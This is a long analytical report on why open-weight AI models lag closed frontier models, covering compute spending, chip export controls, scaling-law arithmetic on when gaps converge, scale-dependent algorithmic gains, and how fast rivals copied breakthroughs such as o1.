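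Larger budgets also let labs pay researchers more. Epoch AI puts early-career researchers' pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a twofold difference even after allowing for the cost of living. A shortage of compute pushes researchers to find more efficient methods, and a poorer company can try an unusual one because it loses less if a run fails. But these methods close the gap only if richer companies cannot use them too. If both sides become three times as efficient, a tenfold difference in compute is still tenfold. Epoch AI thinks the poorer companies probably cannot make up the whole difference, even with help from distillation, but admits that the evidence is limited.

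Developers also buy material for reinforcement learning (RL). An RL environment is a practice setting, such as a copy of an accounting system with a set of books to reconcile, in which a model can attempt a job and a program can score the result. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes a market in which a few American companies pay enormous sums for new environments and datasets, and the followers, many of them Chinese, buy the same things later at a steep discount. The larger budget therefore buys access some months earlier, which is one reason a company's performance need not fall in proportion to its spending.

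This works best for programming, where public code makes similar exercises easy to build. Lambert expects open models to struggle more as the leading companies move into accounting, law and health care, where the useful data is private. He concedes there is very little evidence yet about how open and closed models compare in these fields, partly because the work is hard to test. Followers can also buy second-hand only while sellers are free to resell, so they would lose the discount if the leading companies began to pay for exclusive rights.

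### Chips that money cannot buy

Chinese developers are often limited more by the supply of chips than by money. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in remarks that leaked in July 2026 that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, and that Huawei could give him only 16,000. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Huawei expected to make 750,000 that year for all its customers. Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years and called it "basically unsolvable".

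The chips are also weak. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100, so the chips Liang wanted were equivalent to 100,000 H100s, and he could get the equivalent of 8,000. Huawei's whole output for the year would be equivalent to about 375,000 H100s. Broadcom, which makes AI chips with Google, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor. Without foreign supplies of it, Huawei's output could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

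Liang's remarks reached the public second-hand, and Transformer used them to argue for tighter export controls, but the production estimates also support them. The remarks don't account for how much Chinese developers can do with Western chips. Developers prefer these for training, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented, as Epoch AI notes. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. If he is right, a Chinese company came close to the frontier during the shortage Liang described because it had found a way to use Western chips.

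Transformer reported in July 2026 that the US Congress was considering two bills aimed at these routes. The Remote Access Security Act would stop Chinese companies from using American cloud computing, and the Chip Security Act would tackle smuggling by requiring a way to verify where advanced chips are. In December 2025, however, the Trump administration had announced plans to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes the H200 as the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export there.

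A tighter supply of chips could also make developers release models less often. That would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as the last. Going from a release every six months to one every twelve, for example, would add three months. Other open developers could release models in the meantime, but the Chinese ones depend on the same supply of chips.

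### Why the same advantage might buy less each year

Gundlach and colleagues, whose "meek" developer never raises its budget, argue that even an exponentially widening spending gap will eventually buy the leaders very little. Their argument starts from loss, the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts text. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave the correct token probability *p*, the loss at that step is −ln *p*, and the model's loss is the average over a large body of text. A perfect prediction has zero loss, but text is never perfectly predictable, so even the best possible model would have some loss.

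Experiments have found that loss falls with compute along a power law:

*L*(*C*) = *A* × *C*^(−*α*) + *L*₀

Here *C* is effective compute, *L*₀ is the loss that no model can remove, and *A* and *α* are constants fitted to data. The first term is the reducible loss, the only part that can differ between a leader and a follower. Gundlach and colleagues set *α* at 0.155. At that value, multiplying compute by ten removes only about 30% of the reducible loss, and the next tenfold increase removes about 30% of what remains.

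Both developers' effective compute grows every year because chips get cheaper and methods improve. The paper estimates that cheaper chips multiply it by 1.4 a year and better methods by 2.8, for a combined factor of about 4. The leader's budget also grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. In a simplified version of the model, reducible loss is *C*^(−0.15), where *C* is effective compute. Both developers start at *C* = 1 and become four times as efficient each year, while the leader's budget also quadruples each year. After *t* years, the follower's effective compute is 4^*t* and the leader's is 16^*t*.

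| Years | Leader's compute advantage | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 times | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 3.3 | 100 times | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1,000 times | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1 million times | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 1 trillion times | 0.016 | 0.0002 | 0.015 |

The difference peaks at 0.25 after about 3.3 years, when the leader has a hundred times the compute. By year 10 it has fallen to 0.11, even though the leader then has a million times the compute. It shrinks because the leader has already eliminated almost all the reducible loss, while the follower is still improving at its old rate.

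The timing of the peak depends on the exponent and the growth rates. If *s* is the shared yearly growth in efficiency and *b* the yearly growth in the leader's budget, the peak comes after

ln[ln(*s* × *b*) / ln *s*] / (*α* × ln *b*)

years. In the example *s* and *b* are both 4, which gives 3.3. The paper's own rates give almost the same answer. An older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, moves the peak to about ten years, so anyone who uses the model to date the end of the leaders' advantage is relying heavily on one fitted number. The starting point matters as well. Year 0 is the year in which the follower's budget was enough to train the best model in the world, which for $1,000 means about 2017.

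Customers don't pay for low loss, so Gundlach and colleagues also converted loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Scores follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, and the gap between the two developers again opens and then closes. The leader's advantage lasted longer when they assumed a job that needed several correct answers in a row, an early sign of a problem that some of them later studied.

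Their evidence from real models is mixed. On a harder version of the exam, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens quickly narrowed the gap with the best models at any price. But that price reflects the cost of running a model, which falls faster than the cost of training one. When they used the number of parameters as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap between small and large models seemed to stay constant or even grow. Only the second comparison is relevant to training budgets, and they call its data inconclusive.

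### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

A year later, the same three and two colleagues corrected the argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They still assumed a growing difference in compute, but asked which measures of performance would converge. They proved that any measure with a ceiling will, as long as more compute never lowers it, because both developers approach the same maximum. Exam scores and win rates have a ceiling of 100%, and loss has a floor, which has the same effect.

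On a measure without a ceiling, the gap between leader and follower shrinks toward zero only if the measure grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof also requires the measure to grow without erratic changes of pace.) In the example, the logarithm of compute after *t* years is *t* × ln 4 for the follower and *t* × ln 16 for the leader, which is exactly twice as much. The gap therefore grows every year on a measure that rises with log *C*. On a measure that rises with log log *C*, the gap stays fixed at ln 2, about 0.69, because taking the logarithm again turns a constant ratio into a constant difference. On any measure that grows more slowly than that, the gap shrinks toward zero. Since log log *C* barely rises even when compute grows a millionfold, hardly any measure without a ceiling that people actually use would qualify.

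One measure without a ceiling is closely related to an ordinary exam score. Suppose that answering a question takes *T* tokens and that every token must be right. If the model's reducible loss is *L*, it gets each token right with probability of about e^(−*L*), and the whole answer right with probability of about e^(−*LT*). When errors are rare, the chance of a wrong answer is roughly *L* × *T*, so it falls in proportion to the loss. If the loss falls as a power of compute with an exponent of 0.15, halving the chance of a wrong answer takes about a hundred times as much compute.

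The error rate converges because it cannot go below zero, but its inverse can rise for ever, and so can log(1/error). In base 10, log(1/error) counts the nines of reliability: 1 for a model that is right 90% of the time, 2 for 99% and 3 for 99.9%. In the example, the follower makes twice as many errors as the leader after 3.3 years, eight times as many after ten years and 64 times as many after twenty. The gap in log(1/error) therefore grows from 0.3 to 0.9 to 1.8, even though the difference in loss shrinks for most of that time.

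### A fixed task and the longest possible task

Both descriptions of the example are correct, and which one matters depends on how someone wants to use the model. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One gives the model tasks of a fixed length and checks each result, so once the model nearly always succeeds, a better one is worth little to her. The other wants to delegate the longest task the model can manage, so every improvement lets him delegate a longer one.

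The evaluation group METR measures the second of these by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. If a task has *n* steps and the model fails each one with probability *e*, it completes the task with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which equals one half when *n* is about 0.69/*e*. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the time horizon.

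If we assume the follower gets one step in a hundred wrong in year 10 of the example, the remaining figures follow from the loss table.

| | Error rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, year 10 | 1 in 100 | 90.4% | 69 steps |
| Leader, year 10 | 1 in 800 | 98.8% | 554 steps |
| Follower, year 20 | 1 in 800 | 98.8% | 554 steps |
| Leader, year 20 | 1 in 51,200 | 99.98% | about 35,500 steps |

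With the same models in both columns, the leader's advantage shrinks from about 8 percentage points to about 1 on the ten-step task but grows from fewer than 500 steps to nearly 35,000 on the longest task.

The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that one failure ruins the task. Real agents often notice and repair mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than the formula implies, but some mistakes make later ones more likely. These complications could change how fast the horizon grows, but the gap would close only if they capped the horizon or made it grow more slowly than log log *C*.

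Chess shows how the two outcomes can coexist. Engines can keep getting stronger with more compute, but a cheap phone has long been able to beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a more powerful computer. In some other contests, better performance always helps. If a contract goes to whichever model performs best, the leader can win it every time with an advantage too small to matter for anything else. Fogelson and colleagues expect cheap models to become good enough for some kinds of work while the richest developers keep control of others.

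The distinction between fixed tasks and contests also applies to dangerous abilities. Guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon is close to a fixed task, and much of the harm becomes possible once a model can do it reliably. Limiting a rival's chips would therefore only delay when its models could do so. An attacker who has to outpace an active defender is in something more like a contest, so restricting chips could preserve an advantage for as long as the restriction lasted.

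Even where there is a ceiling, the argument for convergence assumes that efficiency gains reach everyone. If the leading companies keep their best methods secret, the follower improves more slowly and convergence takes longer, although Fogelson and colleagues note that it still happens eventually unless shared progress stops altogether. To stay ahead, the leader must also keep increasing its budget, which it can do only while customers pay for the results. Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar of compute in the first quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Buyers evidently still want better models rather than last year's abilities at a lower price, at least for the work they give Claude.

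### What the arithmetic implies for the lag

In this theory, the follower's loss converges with the leader's even as the follower falls further behind in time. In the second table, the follower is five years behind at year 10 and ten years behind at year 20, when it reaches what the leader reached in year 10. The lag grows by six months every year. The lead can therefore appear to be growing when measured in years and nearly gone when measured by exam scores.

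Open models have not fallen behind at anything like that rate, because their developers also raise their budgets and so are not meek in the theory's sense. If a follower keeps its compute at a constant fraction of the leader's, the lag settles at a constant length. If the leader has *R* times the follower's compute and its effective compute grows *G*-fold a year, the lag is ln *R* / ln *G* years. With a tenfold advantage and the example's sixteenfold growth, the lag is ten months.

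Tests with secret questions put open models eight to ten months behind, about the lag that a tenfold disadvantage in compute would produce if followers had no help from copying or cheap data. Epoch estimates a lag of four months on its general index, which corresponds to only a 2.5-fold disadvantage. Followers may have found ways to make up the remaining factor of four, or open models may do better on public tests than on private ones. The growth rates are too rough to establish which explanation is right, but they show that a lag of less than a year is compatible with a very large difference in spending.

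They also suggest that if the difference grew from tenfold to thirtyfold, the lag would increase by nearly five months. The gap between Anthropic's research compute and the research budgets of MiniMax and Zhipu about tripled between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, but Epoch's estimate of the lag rose by only a month between October and May. The extra spending may not have had time to affect released models. The two companies may also not represent open developers as a whole, since Moonshot makes the best open model and Amazon, which is far richer than any of them, has now released an open model.

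In all these calculations, a better method multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. If some methods give a bigger boost to developers with more compute, a developer with ten times as many chips would have more than a tenfold advantage, and the lag would grow even if nobody's budget changed.

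## Whether new methods favour the developers with the most compute

A better training method won't necessarily help a developer with few chips catch up with one that has more, because some methods save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. The developers with the largest runs would gain most from such a method, even if a small laboratory invented it and published every detail.

### Gains that grow with compute

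Researchers compare two methods by asking how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 3 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10^20, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of three. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, turned this number into a function, because the gain may depend on the size of the run. (Several of them also worked on the theory of "meek" developers.) They define *f*(*C*) so that

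performance of the old method with compute *C* = performance of the new method with compute *C* / *f*(*C*)

If the gain is constant, *f*(*C*) has the same value at every scale, so one small experiment is enough to measure it. If the gain depends on scale, *f*(*C*) changes with *C*, and the concern here is with methods for which it grows. In the graph of capability against compute in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a constant gain moves the whole line sideways, while a scale-dependent gain changes its slope.

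Suppose that every developer adopts a method whose gain grows as *C*^0.2, where *C* is the compute the developer actually spends. A developer with ten times the compute gets a gain 10^0.2, or about 1.6, times as large. In terms of what the old method would have needed, its advantage is now 10 × 1.6, or about sixteenfold. (The formal definition counts *C* in the old method's compute. With the same power, that version gives nearly eighteenfold.)

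The scale-dependent method would lengthen the lag only slightly, because the steeper slope also makes the follower's own compute growth more effective. In the earlier example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute was ten months behind. With the new method, the gap in effective compute becomes sixteenfold, but effective compute grows about twentyfold a year instead of sixteenfold, so the lag is about eleven months. The capability gap changes more, widening by a fifth on an index that rises with the logarithm of effective compute. Fogelson and colleagues note that methods of this kind would not change their results about which measures converge in the long run.

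Keeping a method secret would help the leader far more. If only the leader had a method with a tenfold gain, its existing tenfold advantage would become an effective hundredfold one, and the follower's lag would grow from ten months towards twenty until it learned or rediscovered the method. Scale-dependence therefore matters most if it also determines who finds the method first.

### Where the large gains of the past came from

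Earlier research estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They started with ablation experiments, in which researchers replace one part of a system with an older version and measure how much worse it performs. They tested a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Google researchers introduced the Transformer, a network design, in 2017, and nearly all of today's language models are based on it.

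A study varied one component at a time, retuned the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. No single change halved the compute needed. The largest reduction, a factor of 1.87, came from changing how the network keeps its internal numbers within a workable range. A better optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights) reduced compute by a factor of 1.67, and a better way of marking word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44.

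Multiplying such figures together exaggerates the total. When the researchers reverted four components at once, efficiency should in theory have fallen by a factor of 3.55, but it fell by only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Together, the changes they tested, including the move to the Transformer, improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9 at this scale. Even with generous published estimates for better data and other changes they could not test, the total stayed below 100, which left most of the 22,000 unexplained.

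They then trained Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs, the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the reducible loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The ratio grew because the Transformer's reducible loss fell with the 0.093 power of compute and the LSTM's with only the 0.067 power. A Transformer with four older components had an exponent of 0.089, so those components changed the compute needed by a roughly constant factor, and the difference in exponent came mostly from the basic design. At these exponents, a developer with ten times a rival's compute gets the same advantage in reducible loss when both use Transformers as it would get from 24 times the compute if both used LSTMs.

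A second scale-dependent change was in how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and training text should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, without running an experiment, that the older rule lost little efficiency at the sizes OpenAI had tested but more at larger sizes.

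Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, they reconstructed these gains since the LSTM:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division of compute | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. A developer working with only 10^16 FLOP might have seen a gain of about twentyfold over the same years, which is less than it would have gained from a decade of improving chips.

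The study extrapolates far beyond its experiments, which took about three days on eight old chips. Epoch AI objected that an earlier version drew conclusions about runs of 10^23 FLOP from experiments that stopped at 10^18, or below 10^17 for the LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, although the same two changes still made up most of it. They also used only one kind of LSTM, with a single layer. A two-layer version did worse, but few people have tuned LSTMs for large runs, and better settings might narrow the difference.

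Other evidence suggests that they undercounted scale-dependence by treating mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. This design splits parts of the network into many "experts" and uses only a few for each token. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the advantage over an ordinary (dense) model grew with compute. They predicted a gain of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP. To check this, they built a model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token. After training on the same trillion tokens, it slightly outperformed a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters with less than a seventh of the compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a separate estimate of twentyfold at 10^20 FLOP, so researchers disagree about the size of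 the gain but agree on its direction. The best new design in the more recent *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) had a smaller gain, which also increased with scale and reached 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP.

Much of the progress may come from better data rather than new methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, newer data gave a gain of 12 and newer designs a gain of only 3.7. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less to large models, which have room to absorb poor text, and that new designs were valuable mainly because they stopped very large runs from breaking down. That benefit would go only to developers who can afford such runs, and small experiments cannot measure it.

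Results from released models don't settle the matter either. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how steeply capability rises with the logarithm of compute among models built with the same recipe. If newer recipes depended more on scale, their slopes should be steeper. The slope was 0.18 for Meta's first Llama models, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. But each family contains only a handful of models, and all three are dense Transformers, so a new design could behave differently.

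The largest item in the table, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, has already happened. Moonshot and Anthropic both build on the Transformer, so the switch cannot widen the gap between them any further. Gundlach and colleagues' sequence of newer and larger models improves in efficiency by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but shows no growth when measured against a dense Transformer. This history makes it more likely that the next large advance will be scale-dependent, but the evidence is mostly one example.

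### Why small experiments can miss a good method

A scale-dependent method may look useless to someone who can only do small runs. For example, a researcher could easily mistake a gain of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP for the effect of better tuning. If the gain grows as *C*^0.2, it reaches about 17 at 10^26 FLOP. At 10^18 FLOP, the same method would need more than twice as much compute as the one it replaces, so a sensible researcher would drop it.

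Optimizers give less dramatic examples. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found that methods with similar results at small scale can behave very differently in larger runs. The advantage of one new optimizer, ADANA, over the standard AdamW grew with scale to a factor of about 1.4. Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, found a roughly constant gain when they compared AdamW with an older optimizer. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten optimizers and found that the gain of the fastest shrank from a factor of 1.4 in models with 100 million parameters to 1.1 in models with 1.2 billion.

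Developers can't tell from one small test whether a method's gain will grow or shrink at larger scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Filtering training data may be one of them. Forethought describes research in which filtering helped small training runs but hurt large enough ones. Developers need to test a method at several scales to find out, and the largest can afford to test at more scales and to have more tests fail.

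The advantage may not last long, though. Forethought argues that more compute makes a scale-dependent method easier to recognise, because its lead over a well-tuned older method keeps growing. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a wide margin. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present scale in about twenty months if its compute grows fourfold a year. It could then see the same effect in its own experiments if it tried the method again. Followers usually learn much sooner, because they can see which kinds of model the leaders are selling.

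### How much of the frontier comes from compute

If secret methods explained the leaders' position, their models should outperform others trained with the same compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tests for such a difference among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses a regression to estimate how training compute, release period and developer each affect a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, when the other two factors are held fixed. It attributes the remaining variation to the individual model.

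Researchers found that compute accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. When they broke down the best model's score, compute's share rose from 77% for Llama 2 70B in 2023 to 88% for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between those two models, while methods that spread across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5.

Compute efficiency varied more between developers among smaller models. Nvidia and Microsoft, the two most efficient companies, got as much from each unit of compute as small developers got from about 61 units. DeepSeek got as much as small developers got from 2.3 units. Some of this advantage may come from distillation, because the regression includes the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to train any teacher model. Microsoft's small Phi models, for example, are known for relying on synthetic data.

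Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for compute, release date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. A company's own secrets can't explain the differences between its models, which probably come from specialised training and luck. This suggests that even the best developers don't fully control how efficient their models turn out to be.

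These results fit the view that spending on compute produces the leading models, but the evidence is weaker for the companies that matter most, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their estimated advantages over small developers are roughly tenfold and ninefold, but so uncertain that they may have no advantage at all. Neither company discloses how much compute it uses. The figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside guess of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, about 60 times Epoch AI's estimate for the later GPT-5. If the guess is much too high, OpenAI's methods explain more of its models' performance than these results suggest. When Mertens and colleagues left out every model whose compute estimate came from that source, compute still explained most of the progress at the frontier.

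The regression also assumes that each developer's multiplier is the same at every scale. If the richest companies had a method that worked better in larger runs, the regression would attribute part of its benefit to compute. A high share for compute therefore doesn't rule out such methods, including secret ones.

The data also end just as reinforcement learning was becoming central to progress. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no figures for the compute this uses. When they included the ten, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor. A multiple-choice exam is also a poor test of the long programming jobs for which developers now use reinforcement learning. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis on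 a set of hard mathematics problems, but those models also predated the shift to reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning may itself be scale-dependent. A model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reward its successes, and small models may succeed too rarely. Forethought thinks strong scale-dependence is likely, partly because small models stop improving at a much lower level, but it found no study that cleanly measures how the gain changes with compute. Such a study would be hard to design because reinforcement learning comes last, so its results depend on everything the developer did earlier.

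### Inventions that needed little compute

Developers with few chips have produced methods that the rest of the industry takes seriously. Epoch AI names two from DeepSeek. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the record that a model keeps of the text it has already read, so a long conversation takes up much less memory. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) simplifies reinforcement learning. Older methods train a second model to predict how well an attempt should score. GRPO doesn't need this second model, because it has the main model make several attempts at the same question and compares each one with the group's average. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that better data produced most past gains, but cites MLA as a sign that changes in model design were starting to matter more.

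DeepSeek published both methods, so OpenAI and Anthropic could use them too. Epoch AI adds that the most important advances, including the Transformer and the first reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. This doesn't prove that the inventions required that much compute, because rich companies also employ many of the best researchers.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) measures the requirement more directly. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced it. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no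 more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with no more than eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no calculation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing some of them took a lot of hardware.

Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical one in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and around 1,000 H100s. DeepSeek could meet that requirement even during the shortage Liang Wenfeng described, when he expected chips equivalent to about 8,000 H100s. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the invention of new methods in China.

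His figures understate the resources that research takes. They leave out failed experiments and most of the later checks that an idea still works in large models, where the benefits of a scale-dependent method would appear. They also exclude post-training and anything that closed developers have kept private. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were open models, so the list contains only ideas that were already public.

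Barnett's results and those of Gundlach and colleagues are compatible. The Transformer took little compute to invent, but its advantage over the LSTM grew as compute increased. A small laboratory could plausibly make and publish the next discovery of this kind, with larger companies gaining more from it because they have more compute.

### What kind of breakthrough would break the pattern

A method would narrow the gap if its gain shrank as compute grew. With a gain proportional to *C*^−0.2, a tenfold difference in compute becomes about a 6.3-fold difference in effective compute. The known examples, such as data filtering and the optimizers that Wen and colleagues tested, have modest gains. They improve small models, which helps people who want a cheap open model, but do little for an open developer trying to reach the frontier.

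Steven Byrnes thinks a hypothetical brain-like method might need no more than one gaming graphics card. Such a method would break the pattern more thoroughly, but only if extra compute improved its results little. If a thousand graphics cards produced a much more capable system than one, the largest companies would lead again as soon as they learned the method. Byrnes's argument that training might need little compute doesn't establish that more would add little.

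The pattern may also reflect where researchers have looked. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If compute stayed limited, they might find methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Barnett makes a similar point about scarcity. The closest real test is Chinese developers' shortage of chips, which so far gives this idea little support. Mixture-of-experts, one of the main ways these developers save compute, appears to work better the more compute a developer has.

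Anyone who publishes a promising method can test whether it favours developers with the most compute by training models at several sizes with both the old method and the new one. If the new method's advantage shrinks steadily as the runs get larger, and its results are good enough to compete with the best models, a rich company's extra chips would help it less than before. If the advantage holds steady or grows, an open developer that invented the method would keep its lead only until a larger company had copied it and finished a training run.

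## How quickly rivals have copied past breakthroughs

When a company finds a better method and keeps it secret, its lead lasts until rivals learn the method, find it themselves or get similar results another way. The most closely studied example of how long that takes is OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024 without disclosing how it was trained. Open models matched it after 4.3 months by one estimate and 8.5 months by another, while a third found that they still had not after 11 months. The estimates differ because they use different tests.

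### Three eras of catching up

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues make the broadest comparison in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They think the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles, in which one company pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out what it did and catch up. They count three cycles so far. In the early scaling era, from 2022 to 2024, developers mostly made models larger. In the reasoning era, from 2024 to 2025, models learned to work through a problem at length before answering. In the current agentic era, models carry out long jobs with tools such as a web browser.

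Cloutier and colleagues used different benchmarks for each era because tests that could distinguish between 2023 models are too easy for 2026 models. They chose the tests by popularity and their own judgement. The early tests covered school mathematics, trivia, multiple-choice questions and short programs. For the reasoning era, they used contest mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of obscure expert-level questions. The agentic tests cover software engineering, web research and office work. They chose models based on what they took to be expert consensus, and tested two models where experts disagreed. They ran most of the tests themselves, using software and hardware from the time of each open model's release. Within each era, they set the best result to 100, scored the other models relative to it, and averaged the scores across tests.

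| Era | First closed model | Open model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. In the first era, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and the best early open model, Llama 2 70B, scored 39.9. Llama 3.1 405B later reached 86. In the second, the original DeepSeek-R1 came within 12.1 points of o1-preview in January 2025, and an updated version caught up in May.

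### Does the time really halve?

Three catch-up times give only two ratios, and both depend on which model starts each era. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own agentic tests, but Cloutier and colleagues start the third era with Opus 4.5 because most experts date it from that model's reliability in real use. GLM-5.2 became the first open model to pass GPT-5.2, six months later. Measured from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by about 30% between the second and third eras rather than by half.

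The first era also had a quicker case. DeepSeek-V3 came within 1.4 points of GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release, and Cloutier and colleagues count this as a match. In the next era, open models needed 8.5 months.

Closed developers also began to release models much more often. The average interval between frontier releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Followers have stayed between two and three releases behind throughout. Dividing each era's catch-up time by its interval gives about 2.4 releases, then 2.2, then 2.9. More frequent releases probably bring smaller improvements, which are easier to match.

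Closed labs had already released stronger models by the time open models matched these targets. OpenAI had released o3 when the updated R1 caught up with o1-preview, and Anthropic had been selling Opus 4.6 for about two months when Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5. The SemiAnalysis figures therefore measure how long one advance stays exclusive, which matters to someone waiting for a particular ability to become downloadable. They don't measure the lag behind the best closed model, which shows no sign of halving. The two estimates from Epoch AI are about the same, and *How far behind are open models?*, the comparison across 17 benchmarks, even shows the lag growing.

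Public tests may also overstate the recent open models' abilities. Cloutier and colleagues chose newer benchmarks to limit memorisation, but they acknowledge that developers can still train for public tests. Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their composite, yet SemiAnalysis's staff prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic provides around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

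The catch-up time has probably fallen since 2023, when few companies were trying to build large open models. The evidence is too thin to establish a rate, and if the time halved again, it would be an implausible 2.4 months in the next era. Epoch AI points out that a follower who understood a new model on the day of its release would still have to train its own, which might take three months, to use Epoch's illustrative figure. A follower could be faster only if it had already begun work on the same approach, or if it could add the advance to a model it had already trained.

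### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The reasoning breakthrough was an advance of that second kind. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek could apply the same general idea to DeepSeek-V3, which it had finished in December 2024. It released the resulting model, R1, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and, more speculatively, o1's at 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

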